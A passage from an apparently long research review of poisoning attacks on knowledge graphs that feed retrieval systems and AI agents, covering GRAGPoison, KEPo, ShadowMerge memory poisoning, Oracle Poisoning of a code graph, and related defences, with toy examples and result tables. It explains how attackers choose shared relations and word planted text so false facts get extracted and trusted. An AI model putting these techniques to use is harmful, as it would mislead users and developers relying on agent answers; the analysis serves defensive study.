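The attack also removed much of the benefit of having a graph. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 32.0 percent with RoG's poisoned paths, slightly below the 35.9 percent it achieved without any triples in the SubgraphRAG experiment. The prompts differed, so the small gap means little, but using the poisoned system was apparently no better than asking the model directly.

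All six models are old by current standards, and the newest, DeepSeek-V3-0324, dates from March 2025. Stronger models may have learned more of the true answers and may detect more contradictions. But GPT-4 lost slightly more F1 than GPT-3.5 in both absolute and relative terms, so these results do not suggest that better models are automatically safer.

### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have repeated this attack on other retrieval systems or on current models, but several studies from 2026 are relevant to the result. Kumar and Mishra describe their own attack, which targets the wording of questions, as complementary to this one, and they call write access to the graph "a strong and often unrealistic capability". That objection applies more to a company's private graph than to an openly edited one such as Wikidata.

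*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) compares errors within two hops of a question's entities with errors spread over the whole graph for that question. For most of the existing systems tested, F1 fell more gradually when the errors were spread out, because fewer touched the paths that the systems used. The paper's own system, CS-RAG, checks whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient and can recover information from text. Its F1 stayed nearly stable in both cases. The errors included missing information and were not designed to promote a chosen answer, so these results do not show that CS-RAG would resist Zhao and colleagues' attack.

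Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *DMI-RAG*, altered up to 30 percent of the links in Wikidata5M, an extract of Wikidata, with equal shares of insertions, deletions and changed relations. At 30 percent, the exact-match score of a conventionally fine-tuned Qwen-7B model on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, fell from 38.2 to 19.5 percent. This is a relative loss of 49 percent, compared with 81 percent for RoG after an attack that added about 0.5 percent to each extract. The systems, questions and graphs differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the view that a few well-placed triples can do more damage than many spread across a graph. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding more than four triples per target answer had little extra effect.

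*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) tests an attack that deletes 5 percent of the triples in the evidence for a question, starting with those that bridge parts of the graph. *KEPo* (2026) attacks the text from which a system builds its graph, so the attacker does not need to write to the graph.

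## How can one false relation spoil the answers to many questions?

Zhao and colleagues prepared up to 20 false triples for each question they attacked. An attacker targeting many questions may need far fewer per question, because the paths to different answers often share a triple. A false version of that triple affects every question whose path includes it.

### Five questions and one altered edge

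Suppose the Manchester graph also records the capitals of Massachusetts and England, a local beach, and Casey Affleck's birthplace (Falmouth, Massachusetts). An attacker replaces (Manchester, city of, Massachusetts) with (Manchester, city of, England).

| | Question | True path | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In which country did the crew film *Manchester by the Sea*? | film → Manchester → Massachusetts → United States | United States | United Kingdom |
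| 2 | What is the capital of the region where they filmed it? | film → Manchester → Massachusetts → Boston | Boston | London |
| 3 | In which country is Singing Beach? | Singing Beach → Manchester → Massachusetts → United States | United States | United Kingdom |
| 4 | What is Casey Affleck's country of birth? | Casey Affleck → Falmouth → Massachusetts → United States | United States | United States |
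| 5 | What is the capital of Massachusetts? | Massachusetts → Boston | Boston | Boston |

One edit changes three of the five answers. The answers to questions 4 and 5 stay the same because their paths don't use the link between Manchester and Massachusetts. If the true triple were still in the graph, a formal query would return both the true and the false answer to each of questions 1 to 3.

Changing the country of Massachusetts would also spoil three answers (questions 1, 3 and 4). The attacker could then spoil the other two by changing the state's capital, so two edits are enough for all five. Starting with the Manchester edge would take three edits, because it leaves questions 4 and 5, which share no triple.

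### Choosing a relation that many questions share

*GraphRAG under Fire* presents GRAGPoison, an attack that exploits such shared relations. In that paper, a "relation" is a link between two particular entities, so it corresponds to a triple. The attack works on systems that build their own graph. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, a language model extracts entities and relations from a collection of documents. The system then groups closely linked entities into communities and summarises each one. The attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot see the graph.

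The attacker therefore has to use the questions to guess the paths. A language model breaks each question into steps and looks for steps that several questions share. For example, "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on which attack technique Stuxnet uses. A program picks the relation that the most questions need, sets those questions aside, and repeats until it has covered every question. This does not always find the smallest set of relations. On the toy graph, two edges tie for the most questions, and picking the Manchester edge leads to three edits instead of two.

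The planted text claims that Stuxnet now uses a different technique. Further planted text links both that technique and Stuxnet to five supporting entities. GraphRAG first selects entities that resemble the question, then prefers relations between two selected entities and relations whose entities have many links, so a false claim without these extra links would rank low. Going from no supporting relations to three raised the attack's success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points.

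The researchers compared GRAGPoison with PoisonedRAG, a standard passage attack. PoisonedRAG plants five passages for each question, each combining the question's wording with a wrong answer. The tests used four sets of about 300 questions. GraphRAG ran on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o wrote the false text. The table shows the percentage of questions the system answered wrongly. Plain retrieval means a system that searches passages without a graph.

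| Questions | PoisonedRAG, plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | GRAGPoison, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

On LightRAG, a lighter system of the same kind, GRAGPoison had success rates of 77 to 95 percent and PoisonedRAG 57 to 63 percent. The researchers suggest that the graph weakens PoisonedRAG because the model that extracts claims for the graph drops or corrects some false ones, and those that remain have few links. Any wrong answer counts as a success here, and the paper does not report how often the systems were wrong before the attack, so the gap between the two attacks is more informative than either success rate.

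Each false relation served 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, but GRAGPoison used only 16 to 32 percent fewer tokens per question than PoisonedRAG, because the supporting relations need text too. GRAGPoison's average was 105 to 133 tokens per question. In the paper's introduction, the researchers give the reduction as 68 percent, apparently by mistake, since in the best case GRAGPoison used 68 percent *as much* text as PoisonedRAG. They also acknowledge that the reduction depends on the target questions having relations in common.

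The false relation had no measured effect on randomly chosen questions outside the target set, but few of those questions would be answered by a path that crosses it. On the toy graph, an attacker interested only in question 1 would also change the answers to questions 2 and 3.

### Tying the false fact to a true one

*KEPo* (Knowledge Evolution Poison) presents the false fact as the latest stage of a development that began with the true fact. The attacker first asks the system the question and notes the right answer. The attacker then writes text that starts from the entities in that answer, because the graph already connects them well and the system is likely to retrieve them. In a variant, the attacker also adds text that links the false facts planted for different questions. This text pairs questions that have similar target answers and connects the best-connected entity of each.

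The researchers used MuSiQue and two sets from GraphRAG-Bench, one about little-known old fiction and the other about cancer guidelines. They planted one text per question, and success stopped rising once the texts reached about 100 to 120 words. An attack counted as a success only if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer and did not contradict it. The table shows average success rates in percent. Local search starts from individual entities or relations, while global search ranks summaries of larger parts of the graph. CorruptRAG is a newer passage attack, and HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system.

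| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo | KEPo, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

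All the attacks, including those designed for graphs, did worse against graphs than against plain retrieval. Linking the false facts to one another added less than two points on every graph system, so most of KEPo's strength seems to come from linking each false fact to a true one. The results on LightRAG were similar whether Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-14B or Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers.

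GRAGPoison scored below CorruptRAG on average in all five graph settings. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but KEPo's developers had to rebuild GRAGPoison from its description, and they gave it one text per question. The original attack uses three versions of each false relation and adds text for five supporting entities. Also, the "GraphRAG" in this table is Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of Microsoft's system.

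### Changing words in existing text

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, assume an attacker who edits existing documents, as someone might edit Wikipedia. Their targeted attack begins with an entity in the question and looks for the community in which a small edit should have the most effect:

vulnerability = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many links the entity has within the community, C is its betweenness (how often it lies on shortest paths), and L is the length of the community's summary. The score is high when the entity is central and the summary is short, which leaves less to rewrite. The program then considers only text about the entity and its direct neighbours. It ranks the passages by importance in the graph (half the weight), similarity to the question and emotional tone, and GPT-4o rewrites the top ones. The success rate was 56 percent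 with one rewritten passage, 81 percent with two and 91 percent with three.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Microsoft's GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini, using 20 to 30 questions per text.

| Text | Words changed, average | Words changed, minimum | Targeted attack | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 155 | 48 | 93.1% | 71.5% |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 325 | 76 | 89.5% | 68.9% |
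| Wikipedia on the Japanese asset price bubble | 334 | 113 | 91.2% | 70.8% |

The paper highlights 93.1 percent success with 48 changed words, but this combines the best success rate with the smallest edit. There are also so few questions that one answer changes the result by three to five percentage points. The attacker supposedly has no access to the graph, but computing the vulnerability score requires a graph, so the attacker would have to build a substitute from the same text.

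Their universal attack comes closer to spoiling many answers with one edit. To build a graph, the extracting model has to recognise when two phrases refer to the same thing. If a text says "The crew filmed in Manchester. The town is in Massachusetts," the model can link Manchester to Massachusetts. Replacing "the town" with a vaguer phrase could break that link, and the graph would then have no path to the answers for all three questions that rely on it. The attack makes such changes throughout a document without targeting a particular answer.

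Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince* lowered accuracy from 95 to 50 percent on GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 percent on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms lowered it only to 85 percent on both. Only 14 to 35 percent of the graphs' links remained after the attack. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation, because a language model can extract different links from the same text on different runs, and Wen and colleagues do not report how much an unaltered graph changes when they rebuild it.

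*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also targets the connections in the graph, by swapping entities in the text for others of the same type, such as one place for another. Replacing Massachusetts with England in a sentence about Manchester would produce the altered edge in the toy graph. The attack selects hubs, which hold the whole graph together, and bridges, which lie on the path to a particular answer. In the toy graph, Massachusetts is a hub because all five questions depend on it, while Manchester is a bridge for three of them. The attack is meant to lead the system into dead ends rather than to a chosen answer. Xiao and colleagues agree that graph-based systems resist ordinary text poisoning, and report that on several benchmarks LogicPoison lowered performance more than earlier attacks did.

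### A comparison under equal conditions

These papers differ in their questions, systems and definitions of success, and in each case the researchers tested their own attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026), a master's thesis, compared shared-relation poisoning with passage injection on a single system. The system used LightRAG with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on official guidance to the UK building regulations. Its graph had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The 150 questions mostly asked for specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

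Both attacks could plant five passages per question. An attack succeeded if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the attacker's value, lacked the right one and was not a refusal. Before running the attacks, He registered the prediction that shared-relation poisoning would do better. It succeeded on 22 questions, and passage injection succeeded on 33. Only passage injection succeeded on 20 questions, and only shared-relation poisoning succeeded on nine. This suggests that passage injection was stronger, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

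The thesis rules out some simple explanations for the difference between the two attacks. LightRAG retrieved the planted text for nearly every question in both. The program could not build a shared-relation attack for seven questions, but excluding them still leaves 22 successes against 31.

Both rates are much lower than in the earlier papers because they were scored strictly. On a looser measure, the right value was missing from about 61 percent of answers after passage injection, close to the 57 to 63 percent that *GraphRAG under Fire* reports for PoisonedRAG on LightRAG. The two studies disagree on shared-relation poisoning, the attack designed for graphs, where the right value was missing from only about 51 percent of answers, compared with 77 to 95 percent for GRAGPoison.

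Part of the disagreement probably comes from how He adapted GRAGPoison. The thesis left out the claim that the false relation is more recent, to keep the comparison focused on the graph. In GRAGPoison's own tests, removing that claim lowered success by 18 points on average. The planted text also contradicted where a rule applies, while the passage attack stated a false value directly, which makes the strict criterion easier for the passage attack to meet.

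The thesis therefore does not support the view that attacking shared relations works better than planting passages, at least without the claim of recency. It also leaves open whether a graph weakens passage injection. In an extra test without the graph, passage injection lowered accuracy on the targeted questions from 92 to 71 percent of those answered, but this test differed too much from the main one to isolate the graph's effect. The thesis also does not test the main appeal of attacking shared relations, which is that a small amount of text can affect many questions, because each question had its own five passages. A fairer test would give both attacks the same total amount of text for a group of questions known to share relations.

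A smaller experiment in the thesis supports KEPo's approach. For three provisions, He planted a notice of a fictitious 2026 amendment. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as current. None counted as a success because they also mentioned the true value as the earlier requirement, but a builder who followed them would still use the wrong number.

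## What happens when an AI agent queries a falsified graph?

Some AI agents query a graph themselves instead of receiving evidence that a separate program has selected. To answer the film question, an agent might look up the filming location of *Manchester by the Sea* and then look up which region Manchester belongs to.

A retriever such as SubgraphRAG scores triples by relevance, so a false triple has to score well to reach the prompt. When an agent queries a graph database, the database returns every match without ranking by similarity, so a false triple only has to fit the pattern in the query. However, the attacker can't be sure which query the agent will write.

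The result also reaches the model differently, because chat models receive a conversation as labelled messages and a query result is labelled as tool output, separate from the user's words. Many developers connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections.

An agent can reason correctly from false records and still reach a false conclusion. *Oracle Poisoning* (May 2026), by Ben Kereopa-Yorke of Microsoft and colleagues, includes this in its definition of the attack. In the notation used earlier, f(q, T′) differs from f(q, T), although the agent's reasoning from T′ is consistent.

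### False records about software

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues worked with a production graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a large body of software, including which functions call one another and which packages a project depends on. Agents query it in Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j graph database. The agents' sessions shared a database connection that allowed writing, so any signed-in user could have changed the graph.

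The researchers designed six attacks:

| What was false | Conclusion it led to |
|---|---|
| A package version newer than any real one | Developers should use the fake version |
| A package that depends on a malicious library | The library is a legitimate indirect dependency |
| A function that cleans users' input | The software is protected against SQL injection |
| The place where security logs go | Someone is monitoring security events |
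| Insecure code recorded as established practice | Developers should copy the code |
| Security details of an existing function | Developers have fixed a known weakness |

SQL injection means inserting database commands into a program through its input, such as a search box. Before the graph was falsified, the agent found no function that cleaned the input and answered that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it followed the false links to the invented function and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated". In a follow-up, the agent also searched the records of development work and found no trace of the function. It discounted this, noting that such records don't cover every change to the code.

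A true triple contradicted the false Manchester triple, but none contradicted the invented function, because graphs rarely record that something does not exist. The fake package version worked more like Ganymede in the question about Saturn's largest moon. The agent looked for the highest version number, so a fake higher one replaced the right answer.

### Nine models and a yes-or-no question

In the main test, nine models used a tool that queried the graph to check whether a particular function was protected against SQL injection. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each model had 30 trials. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim.

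The raters at first classed six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, which added caveats, as mixed. The researchers reclassified them because the answers still accepted the claim. Under this stricter scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 80 percent of its trials, and the other models accepted it in all of theirs. A second test, with the fake package version, had the same outcome in all 270 trials.

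These numbers do not depend on the size of the production graph. In the main test, the tool returned the same prepared reply regardless of the model's query. The researchers got the same rates when they repeated the test with a live Neo4j database containing the false records, but this was not the 42-million-node graph. The trials therefore show what models do after receiving a false record. They provide little evidence of how often an agent's own queries would find one in a very large graph.

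The number of trials also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Asking one question thirty times shows only that a model answers it consistently. The result covers two false claims, which nine models accepted almost without exception.

It is also unclear what the agent should have answered. It had one source, was told to use it, and was asked a yes-or-no question. A human reviewer given the same query result might well have said yes too. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test people, so the results do not show that models are more likely than human analysts to accept false facts.

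The models rejected crude forgeries with suspicious names. They also rejected most of the insecure code, with each of the three models accepting it in 0 to 20 percent of ten trials, because they recognised it as bad practice whatever the graph recorded about it. They would not be able to recognise a false claim about a company's private software in this way, because they have no knowledge of their own to compare it with.

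### Asking an open question

The models accepted the false claim less often when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked for a general analysis of the function's security instead of a yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 3.3 percent of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2 percent. The researchers conclude that the yes-or-no wording contributed to the 100 percent result. They defend the wording as the most common way to query an agent, but give no data on how people phrase such questions.

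According to the researchers, models that received the open question tended to hedge instead of committing to a verdict, so the lower rates do not show that the models noticed the forgery. The open question reduced how often models endorsed the false claim outright, but its effect on users is harder to judge, because a hedged answer can still list the invented function among the software's protections, which could mislead a developer.

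### Plain text and tool output

The researchers also compared three ways of giving a model the false records: as plain text in the prompt, as simulated tool output, and through a working tool. The table shows acceptance rates in percent, with 30 trials in each case.

| Model | Plain text | Simulated tool output | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
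| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected the claim every time it appeared in plain text and accepted it every time a working tool returned it. A test that pastes false facts into a prompt can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be as an agent.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues go too far in attributing GPT-5.1's reversal solely to the way the data arrived, because its answers in plain text were also unstable. In some trials, the names of the false functions began with a label marking them as part of a security test. GPT-5.1 accepted the claim in all 20 trials with the label and in none of the 20 without it. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only in plain text, did the same. Such a label ought to make a model more suspicious, and the paper does not explain why it had the opposite effect.

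Tool output is not always more persuasive than a user's message. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the false claim in 16 forms, with ten trials of each. It accepted the claim every time the user's message contained it or a tool returned it as JSON, a structured data format. When the tool returned ordinary text, the acceptance rate ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that whether it matters if a false result comes from a tool or from the user depends on the kind of tool. They tested six models and counted how often the false results appeared in the final answer. The models repeated false calculation results in 40.2 percent of cases when a tool that runs code returned them, compared with 1.8 percent when the user supplied them. For false web search results, the rates were 75.4 percent from the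 tool and 77.4 percent from the user. One possible reason is that models can redo a calculation but often can't check a search result from memory. If so, the source should matter little for a private code graph, which makes GPT-5.1's reversal harder to explain.

### Altering a record without adding a node

In the sixth attack, the researchers changed the recorded properties of an existing function to describe it as protected against SQL injection and reviewed by the security team. The attack still uses part of a budget even though it adds no node. Because the node has a genuine history, a search for recently added nodes would not find it.

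GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the altered record in all 89 valid trials. When the researchers also showed them the unaltered record, the models still accepted the altered one in 88 of 89 trials. These tests used plain text, but the models also accepted the altered record in every trial of a smaller check with a tool, which had ten trials per model.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the altered properties, although they had rejected the invented function in plain text. The wording probably explains part of the difference. The prompt asked whether, based on these properties, developers had dealt with the weakness, and the properties contained almost exactly that claim. Seeing both versions of the record did not help much because a real repair would have changed it in the same way. The agent would need evidence from outside the graph, such as the code itself,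 to tell a real repair from a falsified one.

### False relations in an agent's memory

Some agents also write to a graph. They extract entities and relations from conversations, merge duplicates, store the result and look it up in later conversations. If several people share the graph, one user's message can affect another user's answers.

*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has an ordinary user account and sends the agent a single message. The attacker can't see or edit the graph, so the memory system must extract the false claim as a relation, attach it to the right entity and retrieve it when another user asks the target question. A plainly stated falsehood often fails at one of these stages.

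The attack creates a relation that competes directly with a true one:

true relation: (a, r, v)
false relation: (a, r′, v′), where the system treats r′ as equivalent to r, and v′ contradicts v

Suppose the memory contains (Manchester, city of, Massachusetts), and the attacker's message leads it to store (Manchester, located in, England). If the system treats "city of" and "located in" as the same kind of relation, a question about Manchester's location will retrieve both. The memory systems that Luo and colleagues studied store both values without resolving the contradiction. In the paper's own example, the question is whether nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. The right answer is yes, but a false relation attached to nitric oxide makes the agent answer no.

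To prepare the message, the attacker chooses an entity that the target question is likely to bring up, works out a conflicting relation for it, and words the claim so that the memory system will extract that relation. Because the memory system is hidden, the attacker uses publicly available models in its place. On a subset of the tests, replacing any one of the three steps with a simpler version lowered the success rate from 91 percent to between 54 and 57 percent.

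The main tests ran on Mem0, a widely used memory system, with GPT-5.5 both extracting the relations and answering the questions. Each of the 113 attacks was followed by five target questions. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent gave the attacker's answer or took the attacker's action.

| Attack | Medical questions | Shopping | Workplace tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 35.0 | 44.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 |
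| MINJA | 15.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| GRAGPoison | 13.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |

MINJA is an earlier attack on agents' text memories. GRAGPoison, the shared-relation attack on GraphRAG, was less effective here than in its original tests, but the researchers had to adapt it because their attacker can't plant documents. Agents still completed 97.3 percent of unrelated tasks correctly, compared with 98.4 percent without an attack.

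The false relation reached the model for 94.8 percent of the target questions, so the model almost always followed it once it was retrieved. By contrast, when SubgraphRAG retrieved a target answer on CWQ, it gave one only about half the time. Position may explain part of the difference, because the false relation ranked first in 91.6 percent of the retrievals. The agents also had instructions to use relevant evidence from memory.

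However, the memories were very small. Each contained what the system had extracted from 20 background messages, one true message about the topic and the attacker's message. The system retrieved up to ten relations. The attack still succeeded 90 percent of the time with 40 background messages, but a company's shared memory could hold thousands, including many true statements about the same topic. On Graphiti, another memory system, the success rate was 80 percent in a small test with workplace tools, compared with 92 percent on Mem0. Graphiti stored every false relation but attached only 80 percent of them to the right entity.

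Neo4j's *Structure Is Not Security*, a November 2026 conference talk, describes a working attack that also enters a graph-based memory through text extraction.

### Which models have researchers tested?

The newest models in the tool-based tests in *Oracle Poisoning* were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4, but it returned only errors. ShadowMerge was tested on later models. Besides GPT-5.5, it worked with DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with success rates of 86 to 97 percent depending on the model and its role. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a falsified graph on the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

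Some models missing from the graph experiments have been tested with other tools. Yang and colleagues altered web search results for 90 questions and found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated plausible false answers in 49 to 59 percent of cases. Even when a model had answered a question correctly without searching, it adopted the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time. These rates may be well below 100 percent partly because the questions were about public facts, which a model may already know.

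The closest test to a database query is in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026). Agents analysed small tables with tools such as Python and SQL, while a hidden program altered some of the results without changing the tables. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share of tasks solved correctly fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent. An agent that checked again could often recover because the tables were still correct. In a controlled comparison, agents that tried again gave the right answer in all 48 cases when the new evidence was correct, and in none of 48 when it was also false.

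Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, found a similar recovery on 31 maths problems. One false tool result lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 100 to 81.5 percent, and a compulsory review of the answer restored accuracy to 100 percent. But the tool gave a false result only once per problem, so repeating the calculation produced the right number. A falsified graph returns the same false triple each time the agent repeats the query. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents given persistently misleading tool results can do worse than they do with none.

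## What makes an injected fact look plausible?

In the *Oracle Poisoning* tests, models accepted an invented security function but rejected crude forgeries and most of the insecure code. Whether a false fact passes depends partly on who or what checks it. Type rules, anomaly detectors, language models and human curators detect different problems, so a fact can pass one check and fail the rest.

### Four kinds of plausibility

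A false fact can look plausible because it links entities of the right types, fits the surrounding graph, agrees with common knowledge, or carries credible names and records. Each fact in the table has only one of these properties. Suppose the first three have badly formatted labels and no source, while the last has tidy labels, an official-looking source and a reviewer's name.

| False fact | Types | Structure | Common knowledge | Names and records |
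|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Massachusetts, part of, Mongolia) | Yes | No | No | No |
| (Casey Affleck, married to, Manchester by the Sea) | No | Yes | No | No |
| (Paris, capital of, France), where Paris is the Trojan prince | No | No | Yes | No |
| (Gloucester, married to, Reykjavik) | No | No | No | Yes |

A state can be part of a country, so the Mongolia triple would pass a type check such as the one in ROAR. The second triple lists an actor and a film as spouses, but the graph already links the two closely, so a program that checks only which entities are linked would not flag it. The third triple looks like common knowledge but is false because it is attached to the Paris of Greek myth, whose neighbours in the graph are Helen and Hector. The last triple would fool only a curator who checks its documentation but not its content.

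The false edge from the toy graph, (Manchester, city of, England), has two of these properties. Its entities have the right types for the relation, and it agrees with what most people know about the name Manchester.

Some training methods use the first two properties to score how trustworthy each triple is. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* describes TransT, which bases its scores partly on entity type. For the incomplete triple (?, was born in, State of Hawaii), it would score a person higher than a book. CKRL, an earlier method, also gives a triple a higher score if reliable paths already connect its two entities. This is a sensible way to spot random errors, but an attacker can add the paths too.

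### Supporting paths with the right types

*MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that keeps the types right. The attacker wants an embedding model to predict a chosen false fact but doesn't know which kind of model the victim uses. As in the composition attack covered earlier, the attacker adds a path that would normally imply the fact instead of adding the fact itself.

Suppose the false fact is again (Manchester by the Sea, country of filming, United Kingdom). The attack first looks for sequences of relations that tend to connect the same entities as "country of filming". It does this with the Path Ranking Algorithm, an older technique based on random walks through the graph. One such sequence gives the template

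Manchester by the Sea → *filmed in* → e → *located in* → United Kingdom

where e is an entity that the attacker still has to choose. It must be something that a film can have as a filming location and that can be located in a country, so a place qualifies and a person does not. Among the entities that qualify, a search guided by the gradients of a model's scores looks for the path that most raises the score of the false fact.

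You et al. also show that the success of attacks on unknown models depends on how plausible the triples along the path are. The one-dimensional example for the composition attack (film at 0, Manchester at 1, "filmed in" 1, "located in" 2, "country of filming" 3) suggests why the choice of e matters if we add the United Kingdom at 5 and Halifax, the Canadian port, at 2. A triple's error is the distance between the point its relation leads to and its tail.

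| What the attacker adds | Errors of the added triples |
|---|---|
| The false fact itself | 2 |
| A path through Manchester (the first hop is already in the graph) | 2 |
| A path through Halifax | 1 and 1 |

The path through Halifax needs one more triple, but each of its triples is only half as far from what the model predicts, so each looks more plausible. One step of the composition attack seemed to favour the least plausible supporting triples. If the result in *MaSS* is right, that step probably weakened the attack.

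You et al. tested the attack on six embedding models and report that it works without access to the victim model. They call it "stealthy" because they found that the poisoned models keep working normally on other queries. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because a few triples rarely change average performance on a large graph. Meeting it is also weak evidence that a curator would miss the triples themselves. The type constraints should make the triples harder to notice, although they would still allow implausible ones, such as Massachusetts being part of Mongolia.

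### An owner who falsifies their own graph

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with plausible false facts. It tests AURA, a system that protects companies' valuable graphs from theft. (The paper cites an estimate that Cyc, a graph built by experts, cost $120 million.) The owner mixes false facts into the graph and attaches an encrypted tag to every entity and triple. The owner's system uses a key to read the tags and discard the false facts before they reach the language model. A thief who copies the graph without the key can't tell which facts to discard.

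AURA first picks the smallest possible set of key entities such that every triple in the graph contains at least one of them. It then uses two sources to create false facts about each key entity.

- An embedding model ranks possible tails for a relation that the entity already has, and AURA takes highly ranked tails other than the recorded one. For the triple (Titanic, directed by, James Cameron), this produced (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese).
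- A language model names something of the same category as the key entity, and AURA gives it copies of all the key entity's links. This produced (Sinking of the Lusitania, directed by, James Cameron).

The predicted links are meant to fit the structure of the graph, and the invented entities are meant to make sense to a reader. To choose among the candidates, AURA adds each one to the graph in turn, asks a set of questions and measures how much the answers change:

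score of candidate c = average over questions q of ‖E(answer from G with c) − E(answer from G)‖

G is the original graph, and E turns an answer into a vector that represents its meaning. For each key entity, AURA keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four graphs with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. With the falsified graphs, the systems got 94.3 to 95.6 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. At least one false fact reached the language model for every question. The owner's system, which had the key, gave the same answers as before.

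"Wrong" here includes right answers with something false added. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, these made up 56.6 percent of the wrong answers. Another 24.7 percent were entirely wrong, and in the remaining 18.7 percent the model declined to answer. The false facts therefore replaced the right answer with a wrong one for about 23 percent of the questions the system had originally answered correctly. This is much lower than 95 percent, but still a serious problem for a thief.

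### Could a thief find the false facts?

Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the falsified MetaQA graph. A detector that looks for unusual patterns of links found 4.1 percent of the false triples, one that looks for inconsistent meanings found 3.3 percent, and the two together found 5.5 percent. The most effective method scored every triple with a TransE model trained on the original, clean graph, which a thief would not have. It removed 19.8 percent of the false triples, and the share of spoiled answers fell only from 94.7 to 82.3 percent.

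These low detection rates don't show that a small attack would escape notice. AURA added 252,145 false triples to the 134,741 in the original MetaQA graph, so about 65 percent of the altered graph was false. An anomaly detector flags whatever is unusual, and in this graph the true facts were the minority. Wang and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The damage to answers doesn't carry over to small attacks either, because AURA places false facts throughout the graph, where they almost always affect the entities in a question.

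The detector results also call for some caution. AURA adds one false link or one invented entity for each key entity. The graph has only 43,234 entities, so at most 43,234 of the false triples can be single links, and more than four fifths must come from invented entities with copied links. The detector for unusual links found about 21 percent of the false triples when Wang and colleagues used invented entities alone, but only 4.1 percent in the full version, which consists mostly of the same kind of triple. The reason for this difference is unclear. The TransE test is also puzzling, because a model trained on the clean graph normally has no vector for an invented entity, and the paper does not explain how the model scored triples that contain one.

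The paper also does not report how many true triples the detectors wrongly flagged. A detector that flagged every triple would catch every false fact, so a detection rate means little without this number.

### Four levels of forgery

In AURA, the false facts mostly need to look like their neighbours. In the code graph from *Oracle Poisoning*, the invented function also had names, a file and a history that could look right or wrong. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested this by preparing the same false claim at four levels of skill. The table shows the percentage of trials in which models accepted the claim when a tool returned it. Each model had 20 trials per level, except at the level with correct conventions, where it had 30.

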